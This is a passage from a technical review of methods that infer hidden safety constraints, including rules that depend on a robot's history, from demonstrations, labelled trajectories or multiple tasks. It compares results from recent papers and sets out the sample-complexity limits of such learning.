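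|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 63.0 | 5.3 | 21.9 |
| Move in a circle | 392.2 | 29.3 | 5.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 34.7 | −3.8 | −14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 55.8 | −0.6 | −9.1 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with an unconstrained agent. VICRL had a lower average cost on three of the tasks but performed much worse at two of them. The comparison used only three training runs per method, and some costs varied widely between runs. Neither method came close to the human demonstrators' cost of zero.

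Returning to familiar states does not ensure that a robot obeys a rule that depends on history. Suppose a warehouse robot goes from A to D, while the expert goes to D after B. SafeQIL would apply no penalty, because the expert also visits D.

Shah and colleagues, whose method separates experts with different preferences, use a yes-or-no indicator for whole trajectories, as Scobee and Sastry did. Their derivation would work for any such rule, including Rule 1, but their indicator only checks whether a trajectory visits a forbidden state, and their search considers only states that no expert visited. Their experiments, all on grids, also test only forbidden cells. Over 50 random sets of demonstrations, the method found about 95% of the forbidden cells, and about 13% of the cells it marked were actually permitted. On a 5×5 grid, the neural network method of Malik and colleagues had a constraint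 error of 0.36, higher than both this method and an older maximum likelihood search, and took about 13 times as long as this method. A neural network may therefore work less well than a list of forbidden states on a small grid.

Chou and colleagues (2018) used the idea that a better-scoring alternative the expert passed up must be unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents the newest method, Counterfactual KKT, which applies this idea to systems whose dynamics are unknown. The method first learns from the demonstrations how the system moves. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results, so no robot has to carry out the unsafe behaviour. If a changed sequence is predicted to earn more than the original, including the reward expected afterwards,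 the method treats it as unsafe.

The method also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe a constrained optimum. Roughly, if a small change to an expert's trajectory would increase its reward, a constraint must be blocking that change. For example, if a robot gets more reward the further back it goes but always stops at $x = -3$, there is probably a limit there. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the form of the rule and left only the threshold unknown, the method estimated −2.98 from one half-cheetah demonstration, close to the true value of −3. For the ant, whose demonstrations were further from optimal, it estimated −2.05.

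In the harder tests, a neural network had to learn the constraint without being given its form. On four mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the true and learned unsafe regions as a fraction of the total area the two covered. It averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a fixed data set. On five simulated robots, agents trained with the new method's constraint broke the hidden rules on 34.6% to 96.8% fewer time steps than agents trained with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per 1,000. ICSDICE also had four times as many additional recordings from agents that might have broken the rules, while the new method learned its constraint from safe demonstrations alone. But the hidden rules in all five robot tasks depended only on the current state.

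Zhang and colleagues also tried to apply the KKT conditions to whole trajectories. Training failed numerically on two tasks, and rewards collapsed on the others, so they used a simplified version that treats each transition separately. The full version links steps through the system's dynamics, but the constraint it learns is still a function of one state and one action, so it would not have produced a rule about history either.

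This becomes a problem in the warehouse if AD earns a higher reward than AC but the expert obeys Rule 1 and takes only AC and BD. The method could correctly infer that AD is unsafe because the expert passed up its higher reward, and would train the network to raise the average constraint value along AD. It would also train the network to treat every step of AC and BD as safe. Those two trajectories contain every step of AD, so no function of the current state and action can meet both requirements.

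## 2024 to 2026: inferring history-dependent constraints

A learner can avoid this contradiction if its function also receives a summary of the earlier steps. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, use a recurrent neural network, which reads a trajectory one step at a time and keeps a vector $h_t$ as its memory. At each step, the network estimates the probability that the step is safe, given the state, the action and the memory. The estimate for the whole trajectory is the product:

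$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \prod_t P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, h_t, a_t).$$

This is the product that Malik and colleagues used, with one more input. If the memory records whether the robot has passed A, the network can give the turn towards D a value near 1 after B and near 0 after A. The product is then near 0 only for AD.

### Learning from labelled trajectories

Low and Kumar train their network on trajectories labeled safe or unsafe, rather than on expert demonstrations. The labels don't show which step caused a violation. Once the network is trained, their algorithm SafeSAC-H searches for the highest-reward policy whose runs are safe at least 90% of the time by the network's estimate. The policy also receives $h_t$, so it can act differently after different histories.

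An average of products is hard to optimise, so SafeSAC-H requires the average of the summed logarithms to be at least $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$, which is stricter. If 99% of runs have a predicted probability of 1 and the rest have $e^{-20}$, the average logarithm is −0.2, which fails although 99% of runs are safe. The strictness seems to help in practice, because a version that used the original average missed the 90% target on every task.

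The nine simulated tasks had rules such as these:

- A walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps must stay below a limit.
- A car may spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a zone.
- A server room must not be too hot for two steps in a row.

SafeSAC-H learned policies that met the target but gave up some reward to do so. On three tasks it did better than a version whose policy could not see $h_t$, but that version did reasonably well on almost all the tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that this is because the current state often gives a clue to the history. Some of the rules may also be easy to obey without memory. For example, a robot that never exceeds the speed limit also keeps its average speed within the limit. The results therefore show that a network can learn rules about history, but most of the tasks are a weak test of whether a policy needs history to obey them.

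Labels supply the negative examples that demonstrations lack. In the warehouse, one AD run labelled unsafe and one run of every other kind labelled safe are enough to determine Rule 1. The learner no longer has to reason from the absence of AD in the demonstrations, so the expert's reward and skill don't matter. Low and Kumar add that people can often recognise unsafe behaviour in tasks they could not demonstrate.

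However, something has to produce the unsafe trajectories, and someone has to label them. Low and Kumar recorded about 400,000 trajectories per task while an unconstrained agent was learning in simulation, and labelled them with a script that applied the true rule. At ten seconds per trajectory, a person would need about 1,100 hours to label the trajectories for one task. The trained network classified 97% to 99% of trajectories correctly.

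Their definition of safety also excludes some rules. A trajectory is safe only if every segment is safe, so nothing can make up for a violation. Rule 1 fits this definition, but the shaded-area rule does not, because a robot that starts outside the shade can make up for that later.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), a follow-up, needs fewer labelled runs. It keeps the assumption that violations are irreversible and assigns each step a cost based on how much that step lowers the predicted probability of no violation so far. If this probability is 0.9 after 30 steps and 0.3 after 31, then step 31 has multiplied it by 1/3 and receives a cost of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A standard constrained learner can then use these costs. As the policy changes, the method selects the runs with the most uncertain total cost for labelling.

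On eight simulated tasks with a hidden limit of 25 on the total cost, TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all eight, using between 2,749 and 5,830 labelled runs per task. A simpler method that learned a per-step cost and a threshold did so on three tasks, with 6,000 or 12,000 labelled runs. These counts understate the labelling, because each run had a label every 20 steps and the network had already trained on other recordings. Individual runs can also exceed 25 when the average is below it, and many may have done so on one task, where the average was 24.1. The hidden rule was an additive budget, so the only history that mattered was a running total.

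Other methods learn a readable formula from labels. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) starts from a template in signal temporal logic, which applies temporal operators to continuous quantities. The template might be "always keep a distance of more than $p$ from the obstacle", with $p$ unknown. The method fits the unknown numbers to a few labelled runs, trains a policy under the resulting formula, asks an expert to label the policy's runs, and repeats. An earlier paper, *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also used a genetic algorithm to search for the formula itself. Its labels came from a program that knew the true rule instead of from an expert.

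### ILCL's search for a formula

In January 2026, Cho and colleagues published inverse logic-constraint learning (ILCL) in a robotics journal. The method infers a temporal-logic formula from demonstrations and a known reward, without labels or a template.

Cho and colleagues use truncated linear temporal logic, a temporal logic for finite runs. Its basic statements compare one number in the state with a threshold, for example "distance to red > 0.2". Formulas combine these statements using "and", "or" and five temporal operators: "always", "eventually", "until", "next" and "releases". "Next" refers to the following step. "$\varphi$ releases $\psi$" means $\psi$ must hold up to and including the first step at which $\varphi$ holds, or for the whole run if $\varphi$ never does.

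ILCL alternates between two players, an arrangement it takes from an earlier method for per-step constraints called MTICL. In round $k$, the constraint player looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the policies so far break as often as possible:

$$\varphi_k = \arg\max_\varphi \sum_{i \le k} P_{\pi_i}(\tau \text{ breaks } \varphi) \quad\text{subject to every demonstration satisfying } \varphi.$$

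The policy player then looks among the policies that never violate $\varphi_k$ for the one with the highest reward, $\pi_{k+1}$. If the new policy earns its reward through behavior the expert avoids, the next formula should forbid that behavior.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 for passing A and 1 for passing D, and the expert obeys Rule 1. The expert takes AC and BD, which earn 1 each. An unconstrained policy takes AD, which earns 2. The constraint player needs a formula that AC and BD satisfy and AD violates, and Rule 1 is one such formula. The next policy then takes AC or BD, as the expert does, so no further constraint is needed.

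Rule 2 would have served just as well. It also forbids BC, but no policy took BC because it earns nothing. ILCL chooses between such formulas by size. It scores a formula by the share of the policies' runs that break it, and sets this score $F$ to zero if even one demonstration breaks it. It then subtracts a penalty:

$$F(\varphi) - \zeta\,\bar F\,(n-2)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes when the formula is drawn as a tree, $\bar F$ is the average score of the current candidates and $\zeta$ is a constant. The smallest formulas have two nodes and no penalty, and a formula with eight nodes has nine times the penalty of one with four. Rule 1 is shorter than Rule 2, so ILCL would prefer it. If the true rule were Rule 2, this mistake would be harmless until a change in the rewards made BC attractive.

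ILCL searches for formulas with a genetic algorithm. It starts with some larger random formulas and a sample of simple ones, which apply one temporal operator to one or two comparisons. A state with $\kappa$ numbers gives $6\kappa + 8\kappa^2$ simple formulas, which is 860 for the ten numbers in the navigation tasks below and 4,004 for the 22 numbers in the peg task. The algorithm keeps the best-scoring candidates and creates new ones by swapping branches between two formula trees, replacing or deleting a node, or inserting an operator. A separate optimiser chooses the thresholds for each tree.

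### Training a policy under the formula

The policy player turns the formula into an automaton and trains on the product model, so the policy's input includes the memory value it needs. The remaining difficulty is that the learner gets feedback only at the end of a run, as a yes-or-no answer that doesn't measure how close the run came to satisfying the constraint.

To measure closeness, ILCL uses a *robustness* score $\rho$, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. For "always keep more than 0.2 from red", the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 0.2. A robot that comes within 0.15 scores −0.05. "Eventually" takes the largest value over the run instead of the smallest. The cost of a run that breaks the formula is

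$$c(\tau) = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\min(-\rho,\ \Upsilon)}{\Upsilon},$$

and a run that satisfies it costs nothing. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a cap $\Upsilon$ of 0.1, the robot above has a cost of 0.75. The fixed part $\alpha$ discourages even tiny violations, and the other part rewards the learner for reducing large ones.

ILCL then gives each combination of state, memory value and action the average cost of the stored trajectories that contain it. Suppose each of the warehouse robot's four trajectories is stored once and AD has a cost of 1. Turning towards D after A occurs only in AD, so it costs 1. The same turn after B costs 0. Without the memory value, the two turns would share a cost of 1/2.

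But the two earlier moves, from the dock to A and from A to M, also have a cost of 1/2 each, because half of the runs that contain them are violations. AC therefore has a total cost of 1 although it obeys the rule. This cost shrinks as the share of safe runs in storage grows, but early in training it discourages the robot from going to A.

The policy player treats the constraint as a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The game may not converge in only a few rounds, so ILCL returns the formula whose policy acts most like the expert.

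### Four tasks and their results

Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks. In the first two, a point moves towards a goal on a plane with red, green and blue regions. In the third, a roller wipes the ground between two flags. In the fourth, a gripper tilts a thin peg into a shallow hole, where losing contact would drop the peg. The first two tasks had 20 demonstrations each and the others 100.

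They compared ILCL with three methods that learn per-step constraints, including Malik and colleagues' method and MTICL, and with two imitation methods that divide a task into stages. In the training environments, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, and its highest rate on any task was 32.5%.

The harder test reused the learned constraints in new environments. The navigation area was 1.5 times larger with the regions rearranged, the ground to wipe was wavy, and the holes were tilted by 45° or 90° instead of at most 10°. Each method trained new policies under the constraints or rewards it had learned. Every baseline broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for the imitation method Hier-AIRL in the wiping task, which had a modest violation rate but often got stuck at the start. ILCL again had the lowest violation rate on every task, but its rate on the peg task was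 still 63.3%.

### Wrong formula or disobedient policy?

A run can violate the true rule because the learned formula is wrong or because the policy violates a correct formula. To isolate the first cause, Cho and colleagues took an example formula for each task and evaluated 1,000 runs that fully satisfied it.

| Task | True rule | Runs that broke the true rule | Reward (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
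| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, then green, then blue | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping | No contact before the first flag, firm contact afterwards | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg | Keep the tilted peg touching the hole, and the jaw until insertion | 11.2% | 0.95 |

The first learned formula means almost the same as the true one. It requires slightly larger distances from red and blue, which is harmless, but it counts green as reached at a distance of 0.081 instead of 0.080. Unless a run starts in green, it can satisfy the learned formula and violate the true one only because of this 0.001 difference.

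The ordered-visit formula has a more serious flaw. Writing R, G and B for being in each region, the true and learned formulas are

$$\Diamond(R \wedge \Diamond(G \wedge \Diamond B)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\Diamond B \ \text{until}\ G)\ \text{until}\ R.$$

The learned formula requires the robot to reach red. At every step before that, a visit to green must still lie ahead, and at every step before that visit to green, a visit to blue must still lie ahead. If the robot starts outside all three regions, this enforces nearly the right order, with about one step of slack. But a robot that starts in red satisfies the formula immediately and never has to visit green or blue.

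The thresholds in this formula are also off by 0.001, but that is too small to be the main problem. Runs fell short of the true rule by 0.035 on average, including the 81.5% that satisfied it, so the 18.5% that violated it fell short by about 0.19 on average. Cho and colleagues don't report which runs these were, but an error in the formula's structure would explain the violations better than an error in its thresholds.

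The same calculation for the peg task gives an average shortfall of only 0.002 per violation. The formula learned for this task has slightly loose thresholds, such as a minimum tilt of 34.68° instead of 34.88°.

Most of the peg failures in new environments must therefore have come from the policies. If the example formula is typical, only 11.2% of the runs that satisfy the learned formula violate the true rule. For 63.3% of all runs to violate the true rule, at least 59% of all runs must have violated the learned formula. Cho and colleagues blame the adjustable penalty, which lets a policy accept small violations in exchange for reward, and they point out that a single bad time step counts as a violation. The violations were small on average. A better training algorithm could reduce them without changing the inferred rule, but it could not correct the ordered-visit formula.

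Cho and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a real robot arm. Using the peg constraint learned in simulation, they trained a policy for each of three holes, tilted at 90°, 60° and −25°. Each policy trained for four hours, with at most 10,000 steps on the robot. The arm inserted the peg at all three angles while keeping it in stable contact, but they give no success rate.

### What the failure of a per-step baseline proves

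The baselines had violation rates of over 85.9%. On the navigation tasks, part of this failure was unavoidable because the baselines have no memory. "Avoid blue until reaching green" is a strong "until", so a run that never visits green violates it. A robot at the goal is in the same state whether or not it has visited green, so a per-step constraint can't penalise only the robot that skipped it, regardless of training.

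In the wiping task, by contrast, the state includes the roller's position relative to both flags. If the roller always approaches from the same side, "no contact before the first flag, firm contact after it" is close to a rule about the current state. The per-step methods still broke the rule in more than 85.9% of test runs, so they probably failed to learn a constraint they could nearly express. Malik and colleagues' method had also often failed on the single-number rules of the earlier benchmark.

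A high violation rate alone therefore cannot show that a method lacked memory. The proof that no per-step function expresses a rule is better evidence. To measure how much memory matters in practice, one could give a per-step learner the correct automaton's memory values and see how far its violation rate falls. Cho and colleagues' comparison has no such baseline. They gave all methods the same features of the current state, which rules out one unfair advantage, but only ILCL could construct its own memory.

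### Other temporal methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods infer temporal rules or automata, but they use other evidence than ILCL does or infer something other than a separate constraint.

ILCL rejects a formula if a single demonstration breaks it, so one faulty sensor reading can eliminate the true rule. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for such errors. It assumes that at most $k$ of the yes-or-no readings in each recording are wrong, and looks for the shortest formula that fits at least one corrected version of each recording. If the warehouse's D sensor fires by mistake during an AC run, setting $k=1$ is enough to keep Rule 1. But the method could also treat a real visit to D as a sensor error, so the user needs a good estimate of $k$. The number of possible versions also grows quickly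 with $k$. A recording of 25 steps with three sensors has 76 versions for $k=1$ and 2,851 for $k=2$. The method needs examples of bad behaviour as well as good, and it doesn't train a policy.

*Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) also requires both kinds of example, but 20 or fewer are enough. Its formulas can describe how data change over time as well as which yes-or-no conditions hold. Controllers built from the formulas won every game in configurations that the examples did not cover.

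*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) uses only positive demonstrations, but the user supplies the safety rule. The method learns a probabilistic automaton for the task by *state merging*. It starts with a tree of the demonstrated runs and merges points with similar continuations. Merging lets the automaton generalise, but it can also create unsafe runs. If the warehouse demonstrations are AC, BC and BD, merging "at M after A" with "at M after B" would make AD possible. The automaton must obey the safety rule throughout learning, so Rule 1 would prevent this merge. The rule therefore serves the same purpose as negative examples, but the method can't learn it from the demonstrations.

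Two other methods infer the whole task from an expert's behaviour, without separating what the expert wants from what it must avoid. *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns a signal temporal logic formula together with a controller. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) learns a reward machine from states and policy information, without rewards or labels, and establishes which trajectories are enough to determine it. The method can also request extensions of particular trajectories, which reduces the data it needs. Neither method produces a separate version of Rule 1 that could be reused if the warehouse's rewards changed.

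An agent that can observe its rewards has an easier problem. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn an automaton and the meaning of its symbols from raw observations, including images. Their method outperformed ordinary recurrent networks most on tasks with something to avoid, which they attribute to the immediate negative reward for each violation.

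## What demonstrations can settle as the candidate rules multiply

An expert's demonstrations contain no penalties for violations, so a learner has to infer what is forbidden from what the expert leaves out. This gets harder as the list of candidate rules grows, even with unlimited computing power. If any set of trajectories could be the forbidden set, and the expert has not shown $m$ trajectories, then $2^m$ rules fit the demonstrations, because each of those trajectories may be forbidden or just not taken yet. The most likely rule is the one with the smallest $Z$, which permits only what the expert has shown. Scobee and Sastry avoided this trivial solution by limiting their candidates.

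### Too strict or too loose

Suppose the true rule is Rule 1 and the expert has shown only AC and BC. A learner that chooses a list of forbidden pairs will ban D. This correctly rules out AD, but it also rules out BD, which is safe. A learner that can choose any set of trajectories makes the same mistake, because it permits only AC and BC.

The two learners differ once the expert also shows BD. The forbidden-pair learner must then drop its ban on D and can never rule out AD. The whole-trajectory learner now forbids only AD, which is correct.

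But the whole-trajectory learner first had to see all three permitted trajectories, which takes 5.5 runs on average if they are equally likely. Without constraints, the grid from the X-MEN experiment has 265,729 routes, and an expert who chose among them with equal probability would need about 3.5 million runs on average to cover them all. With a shorter list of candidate rules, a learner can draw conclusions about trajectories it has never seen.

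### How many runs it takes to reject false rules

Suppose a false rule is too strict, and the expert breaks it with probability at least $p$ in each run. The chance that $N$ independent runs all happen to obey it is at most $(1-p)^N$. If there are $H$ such rules, the chance that at least one of them survives is at most

$$H(1-p)^N.$$

To keep this below a limit $\delta$, the learner needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(H/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

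demonstrations. The X-MEN grid has 243 state-action pairs. The table gives the number of demonstrations for $\delta = 0.05$, treating every candidate as a false rule.

| Candidate rules | $H$ | $N$ for $p = 0.25$ | $N$ for $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use this pair | 243 | 30 | 845 |
| Never use both of these pairs in one run | 29,403 | 47 | 1,322 |
| Never use all three of these pairs in one run | 2,362,041 | 62 | 1,759 |
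| Any automaton with three memory values and six labels | 3.1 billion | 87 | 2,473 |

(Replacing $(1-p)^N$ with the simpler but looser $e^{-pN}$ gives 34, 54 and 71 for the first three rows when $p = 0.25$.)

Going from single pairs to triples multiplies the number of candidate rules by 9,720 but only doubles the number of demonstrations the learner needs. That number depends much more on $p$, the probability that the expert breaks a false rule in a given demonstration. If $p$ is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 4, the learner needs about 28 times as many demonstrations.

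The logarithm doesn't keep the bound small when every set of trajectories is a candidate. The 265,729 routes on the grid have $2^{265,729}$ subsets, so the bound is about 640,000 runs even for $p = 0.25$.

The bound can overestimate how many demonstrations the learner needs. In the warehouse, 14 of the 16 possible sets leave out at least one of AC, BC and BD. If the expert takes these three trajectories equally often, it breaks each of the 14 rules in at least a third of its runs, and the bound gives 14 demonstrations. An exact calculation gives 11, because several rules can survive when a single trajectory has not been seen.

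The expert never breaks rules that are too loose, such as "anything goes", so these always survive. A learner can still guard against them by choosing the surviving rule with the smallest $Z$. Let $G$ be the true rule and $C$ the chosen one, and suppose the expert breaks $C$ in less than a share $p$ of its runs. Then $Z(C \cap G)$, the sum over trajectories that both rules permit, is more than $(1-p)Z(G)$. The true rule is also a survivor, so $Z(C) \le Z(G)$. A robot that follows the maximum entropy model under $C$ therefore obeys the true rule with probability

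$$\frac{Z(C \cap G)}{Z(C)} > \frac{(1-p)\,Z(G)}{Z(G)} = 1-p.$$

With 1,322 demonstrations, a learner that considers every rule about two state-action pairs has at least a 95% chance of finding one under which the robot breaks the true rule in less than 1% of its runs. This guarantee holds for both forbidden pairs and whole-trajectory rules, provided that the true rule is among the candidates, the reward is known, transitions are deterministic, and the expert follows the maximum entropy model. It covers only the task in the demonstrations. On a new task, the few trajectories that the learner wrongly permits may be the ones with the highest reward.

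Most methods give users no such warning about small data sets. Zhang and colleagues write that ICRL methods have few theoretical guarantees that they recover constraints accurately. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user choose a confidence level. Their method returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence, and the user can find out whether there are too few demonstrations. Strictness alone is easy to guarantee, because a constraint that permits only AC and BC is always at least as strict as the true one. They therefore also aim for a chosen level of performance.

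Searching through the rules is a separate problem, because a learner that scores every rule about three pairs has to compute $Z$ more than two million times. Cleverer searches also have limits. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) cites two results about finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of good and bad examples. Gold proved in 1978 that this is NP-hard, and Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest.

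### Gold's theorem

The survival bound applies only to a finite list of candidates. In 1967, Gold studied what a learner can do with infinitely many. In his setting, the learner receives permitted strings one at a time, in any order, and guesses the rule after each. Every permitted string eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every rule in a class that contains all finite sets of strings and at least one infinite set. The rules that finite automata can check form such a class.

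Suppose the warehouse robot can wait at M, and the true rule is either "wait at most $n$ steps", for some $n$, or "wait as long as you like". A teacher shows runs without waiting until the learner guesses that the limit is 0. The teacher then adds runs with one step of waiting until the learner guesses 1, and so on. If there is no limit, the learner changes its guess forever. If the learner instead switches to "no limit" at some stage, it will be wrong if the longest wait shown so far is the true limit.

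If every run has at most $T$ steps, there are only finitely many trajectories. A learner that always guesses that the permitted trajectories are exactly those it has seen will eventually be right, so Gold's obstacle disappears. But the learner may need millions of runs, and it can't determine when it has seen every permitted trajectory. Labelled violations, such as those Low and Kumar used, also remove the obstacle, because a single run labelled as breaking the limit rules out the hypothesis that there is no limit.

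Another option is to limit the size of the automaton, which leaves finitely many rules even if runs can be of any length. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* and credit it to Avellaneda and Petrenko (2018). The smallest automaton accepts everything and the strictest accepts only the examples, so they look for an automaton with at most $n$ memory values that accepts every example. They also require that no other automaton within that limit accept all the examples and a strictly smaller set of strings. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey, describes the same combination of a size limit and strictness for temporal logic.

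Roy and colleagues' algorithm starts with the automaton that accepts everything. A logic solver then searches for a stricter automaton within the size limit, and this step repeats until no stricter one exists. The algorithm took about a tenth as many rounds as an earlier method that generated negative examples, but the running time was similar.

The method needs no model of the expert, but the choice of $n$ can determine which error it makes. If the examples are AC and BC, $n=1$ gives no rule, while $n=2$ is enough to give the rule "always pass C", which forbids the safe trajectory BD. ILCL's size penalty involves a similar choice.

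Gold's theorem also leaves out how often strings appear. If an unconstrained robot would wait ten steps in a tenth of its runs, 100 runs without such a wait are strong evidence of a limit on waiting. To use that evidence, the learner needs a model of how an unconstrained robot would behave.

### Several tasks with the same constraint

Seeing a second task can help more than seeing many more runs of the first. The warehouse expert that obeys Rule 1 and gets $\ln 9$ more reward for exiting at C than at D takes BD in one run out of 19. Only a BD run rules out the false rule "always pass C", and it takes 56 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If a second task gives $\ln 9$ more reward for D instead, the expert takes BD in 9 runs out of 11, so two runs are enough for the same chance.

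The second task also provides stronger evidence for Rule 1. Without the rule, the expert would take AD in 45% of its runs, compared with 5% in the first task, so the gain in log-likelihood from adding Rule 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.60 per run.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses several tasks in this way. Each task has its own known reward and its own policy, and a single constraint has to explain what the experts avoid in all of them. ILCL's two-player arrangement comes from this method, MTICL.

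The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with permeable walls, where the hidden rule was not to pass through them. The ten tasks had different combinations of start and goal. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed. One network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

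Variety in the demonstrations helps only if the experts visit enough of the safe states. In the test by Shah and colleagues, 20 runs from two different experts did not cover enough of them.

Kim and colleagues prove that recovering a per-step cost exactly takes as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 243 on the X-MEN grid. The result also requires that each expert could earn more by breaking the constraint, and that no expert's visit frequencies are a mixture of the others'. They consider exact recovery unnecessary, because a learner needs to know the constraint only in places where it might go in pursuit of a reward.

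Their other result requires less. To estimate how much more each candidate constraint would cost the learner than the expert, on average over tasks and within an error of $\varepsilon$, it is enough to see a number of tasks proportional to

$$\frac{T^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidates. The logarithm is the same as in the survival bound. But halving the error takes four times as many tasks, because the learner is estimating averages instead of waiting for one run to refute a rule. The resulting safety guarantee is also an average over tasks from the same source, so the robot may still behave badly on an unusual one.

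This second result carries over to whole-trajectory rules, as long as the robot's policy has enough memory to obey them. The proof requires costs within a fixed range, but they don't have to be sums over steps. The number of experts required for exact recovery does depend on per-step costs, and in a product model with three memory values it could rise from 243 to 729.

MTICL learns a single per-step cost with a limit on the total. No constraint of this form can express Rule 2, so MTICL can't learn that rule, even from more tasks.

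### A safe set without known rewards

Often nobody knows what reward each expert was pursuing, and constraints make it harder to find out. Suppose a rule lets the warehouse robot pass D in at most 10% of its runs. A maximum entropy expert passes D in 10% of runs whether its bonus for D is −2.2, 0 or 100, because the limit stops it from passing D more often. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves more generally that when a limit restricts a maximum causal entropy expert's behaviour, that behaviour no longer determines the reward, even up to a choice of value function.

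*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by not inferring rewards. Its method, CoCoRL, describes each expert policy by its average feature totals, such as how often it visits each cell. If two policies keep their average costs within the limits, so does any mixture of them, because its average cost lies between theirs. CoCoRL therefore treats a new policy as safe if its average feature totals are a mixture of the experts' totals.

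This guarantee requires safe experts but not optimal ones. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the safe set is as large as possible, since every policy outside it violates at least one constraint that fits all the demonstrations.

With optimal experts and linear rewards, the safe set eventually contains the best safe policy for any new reward from the same source. The true safe set is a shape with flat sides, and each expert tells the learner about one of its corners. If it has $v$ corners, the number $k$ of expert policies that the learner needs satisfies

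$$v\left(1-\frac{\delta}{v}\right)^k \le \delta.$$

This is the survival bound with $H=v$ and $p=\delta/v$. For ten corners and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound requires 1,058 policies. But ten limits on ten features can produce on the order of 100,000 corners, which raises the requirement to about 29 million. A learner that has to estimate the averages also needs many runs of each policy.

The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. On 10×10 grids with limits on visits to certain cells, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, while methods that infer rewards did not. In a driving simulator, it learned from cars turning left and right at an intersection, then drove straight on safely, and it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the optimiser couldn't find a policy inside the safe set, the car defaulted to stopping before the intersection.

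Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only repeat what experts have done, so it may perform very poorly on a new task. The driving test partly counters this objection, because behaviour that differs from the experts' can still have feature averages within the same range. The stationary car shows that the objection still partly applies when the safe set is small.

The same flexibility makes the method unsafe for whole-trajectory rules. If the expert obeys Rule 2, CoCoRL would also accept the coin-tosser, which has the same visit frequencies as the expert but breaks the rule in half of its runs.

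The guarantee does carry over if the features describe whole trajectories. A feature for "passed A and then D" averages 0 for the expert and 1/4 for the coin-tosser, so the coin-tosser falls outside the safe set. But someone has to choose this feature before knowing the rule. Giving every trajectory its own feature would avoid the choice, but the robot could then only mix trajectories the experts had already taken, which is the trivial solution again.

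### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A learner may also be able to request the demonstrations it needs. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function and its uncertainty at each point. The method finds the most uncertain point on the likely edge of the unsafe region. It then requests a demonstration with a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the expert's shortest safe path should touch the edge nearby.

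With a simulated wheeled robot and the hardest of three obstacle shapes, the learner misclassified 5.1% of points when starts and goals were chosen at random and 0.4% with this method. For a simulated quadcopter, the share fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. Most of the improvement was near the edges of obstacles, because both methods classified most of the interior correctly.

This evidence is experimental, and the constraint applies to one state at a time. A rule such as "never D after A" does not correspond to any edge in the robot's ordinary state space. Choosing M as the starting state would reveal nothing about the rule, because the learner also has to control what the robot did before M.

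The idea of asking about whatever is most uncertain also applies here. If every request ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 8 requests would be enough for the 243 single-pair rules, 15 for the rules about two pairs and 22 for those about three. For the same three sets of rules, the survival bound with $p = 0.25$ gives 30, 47 and 62.

In the warehouse, two tasks can distinguish between Rule 1, Rule 2 and no rule if the expert always maximises its reward. One task rewards passing A and D. An expert with no rule takes AD, while an expert under either rule does not. The other task rewards passing B and C, and the expert takes BC under Rule 1 but not under Rule 2. An expert who sometimes takes a suboptimal trajectory would have to repeat each task several times, because a single run without AD or BC could be a lapse.
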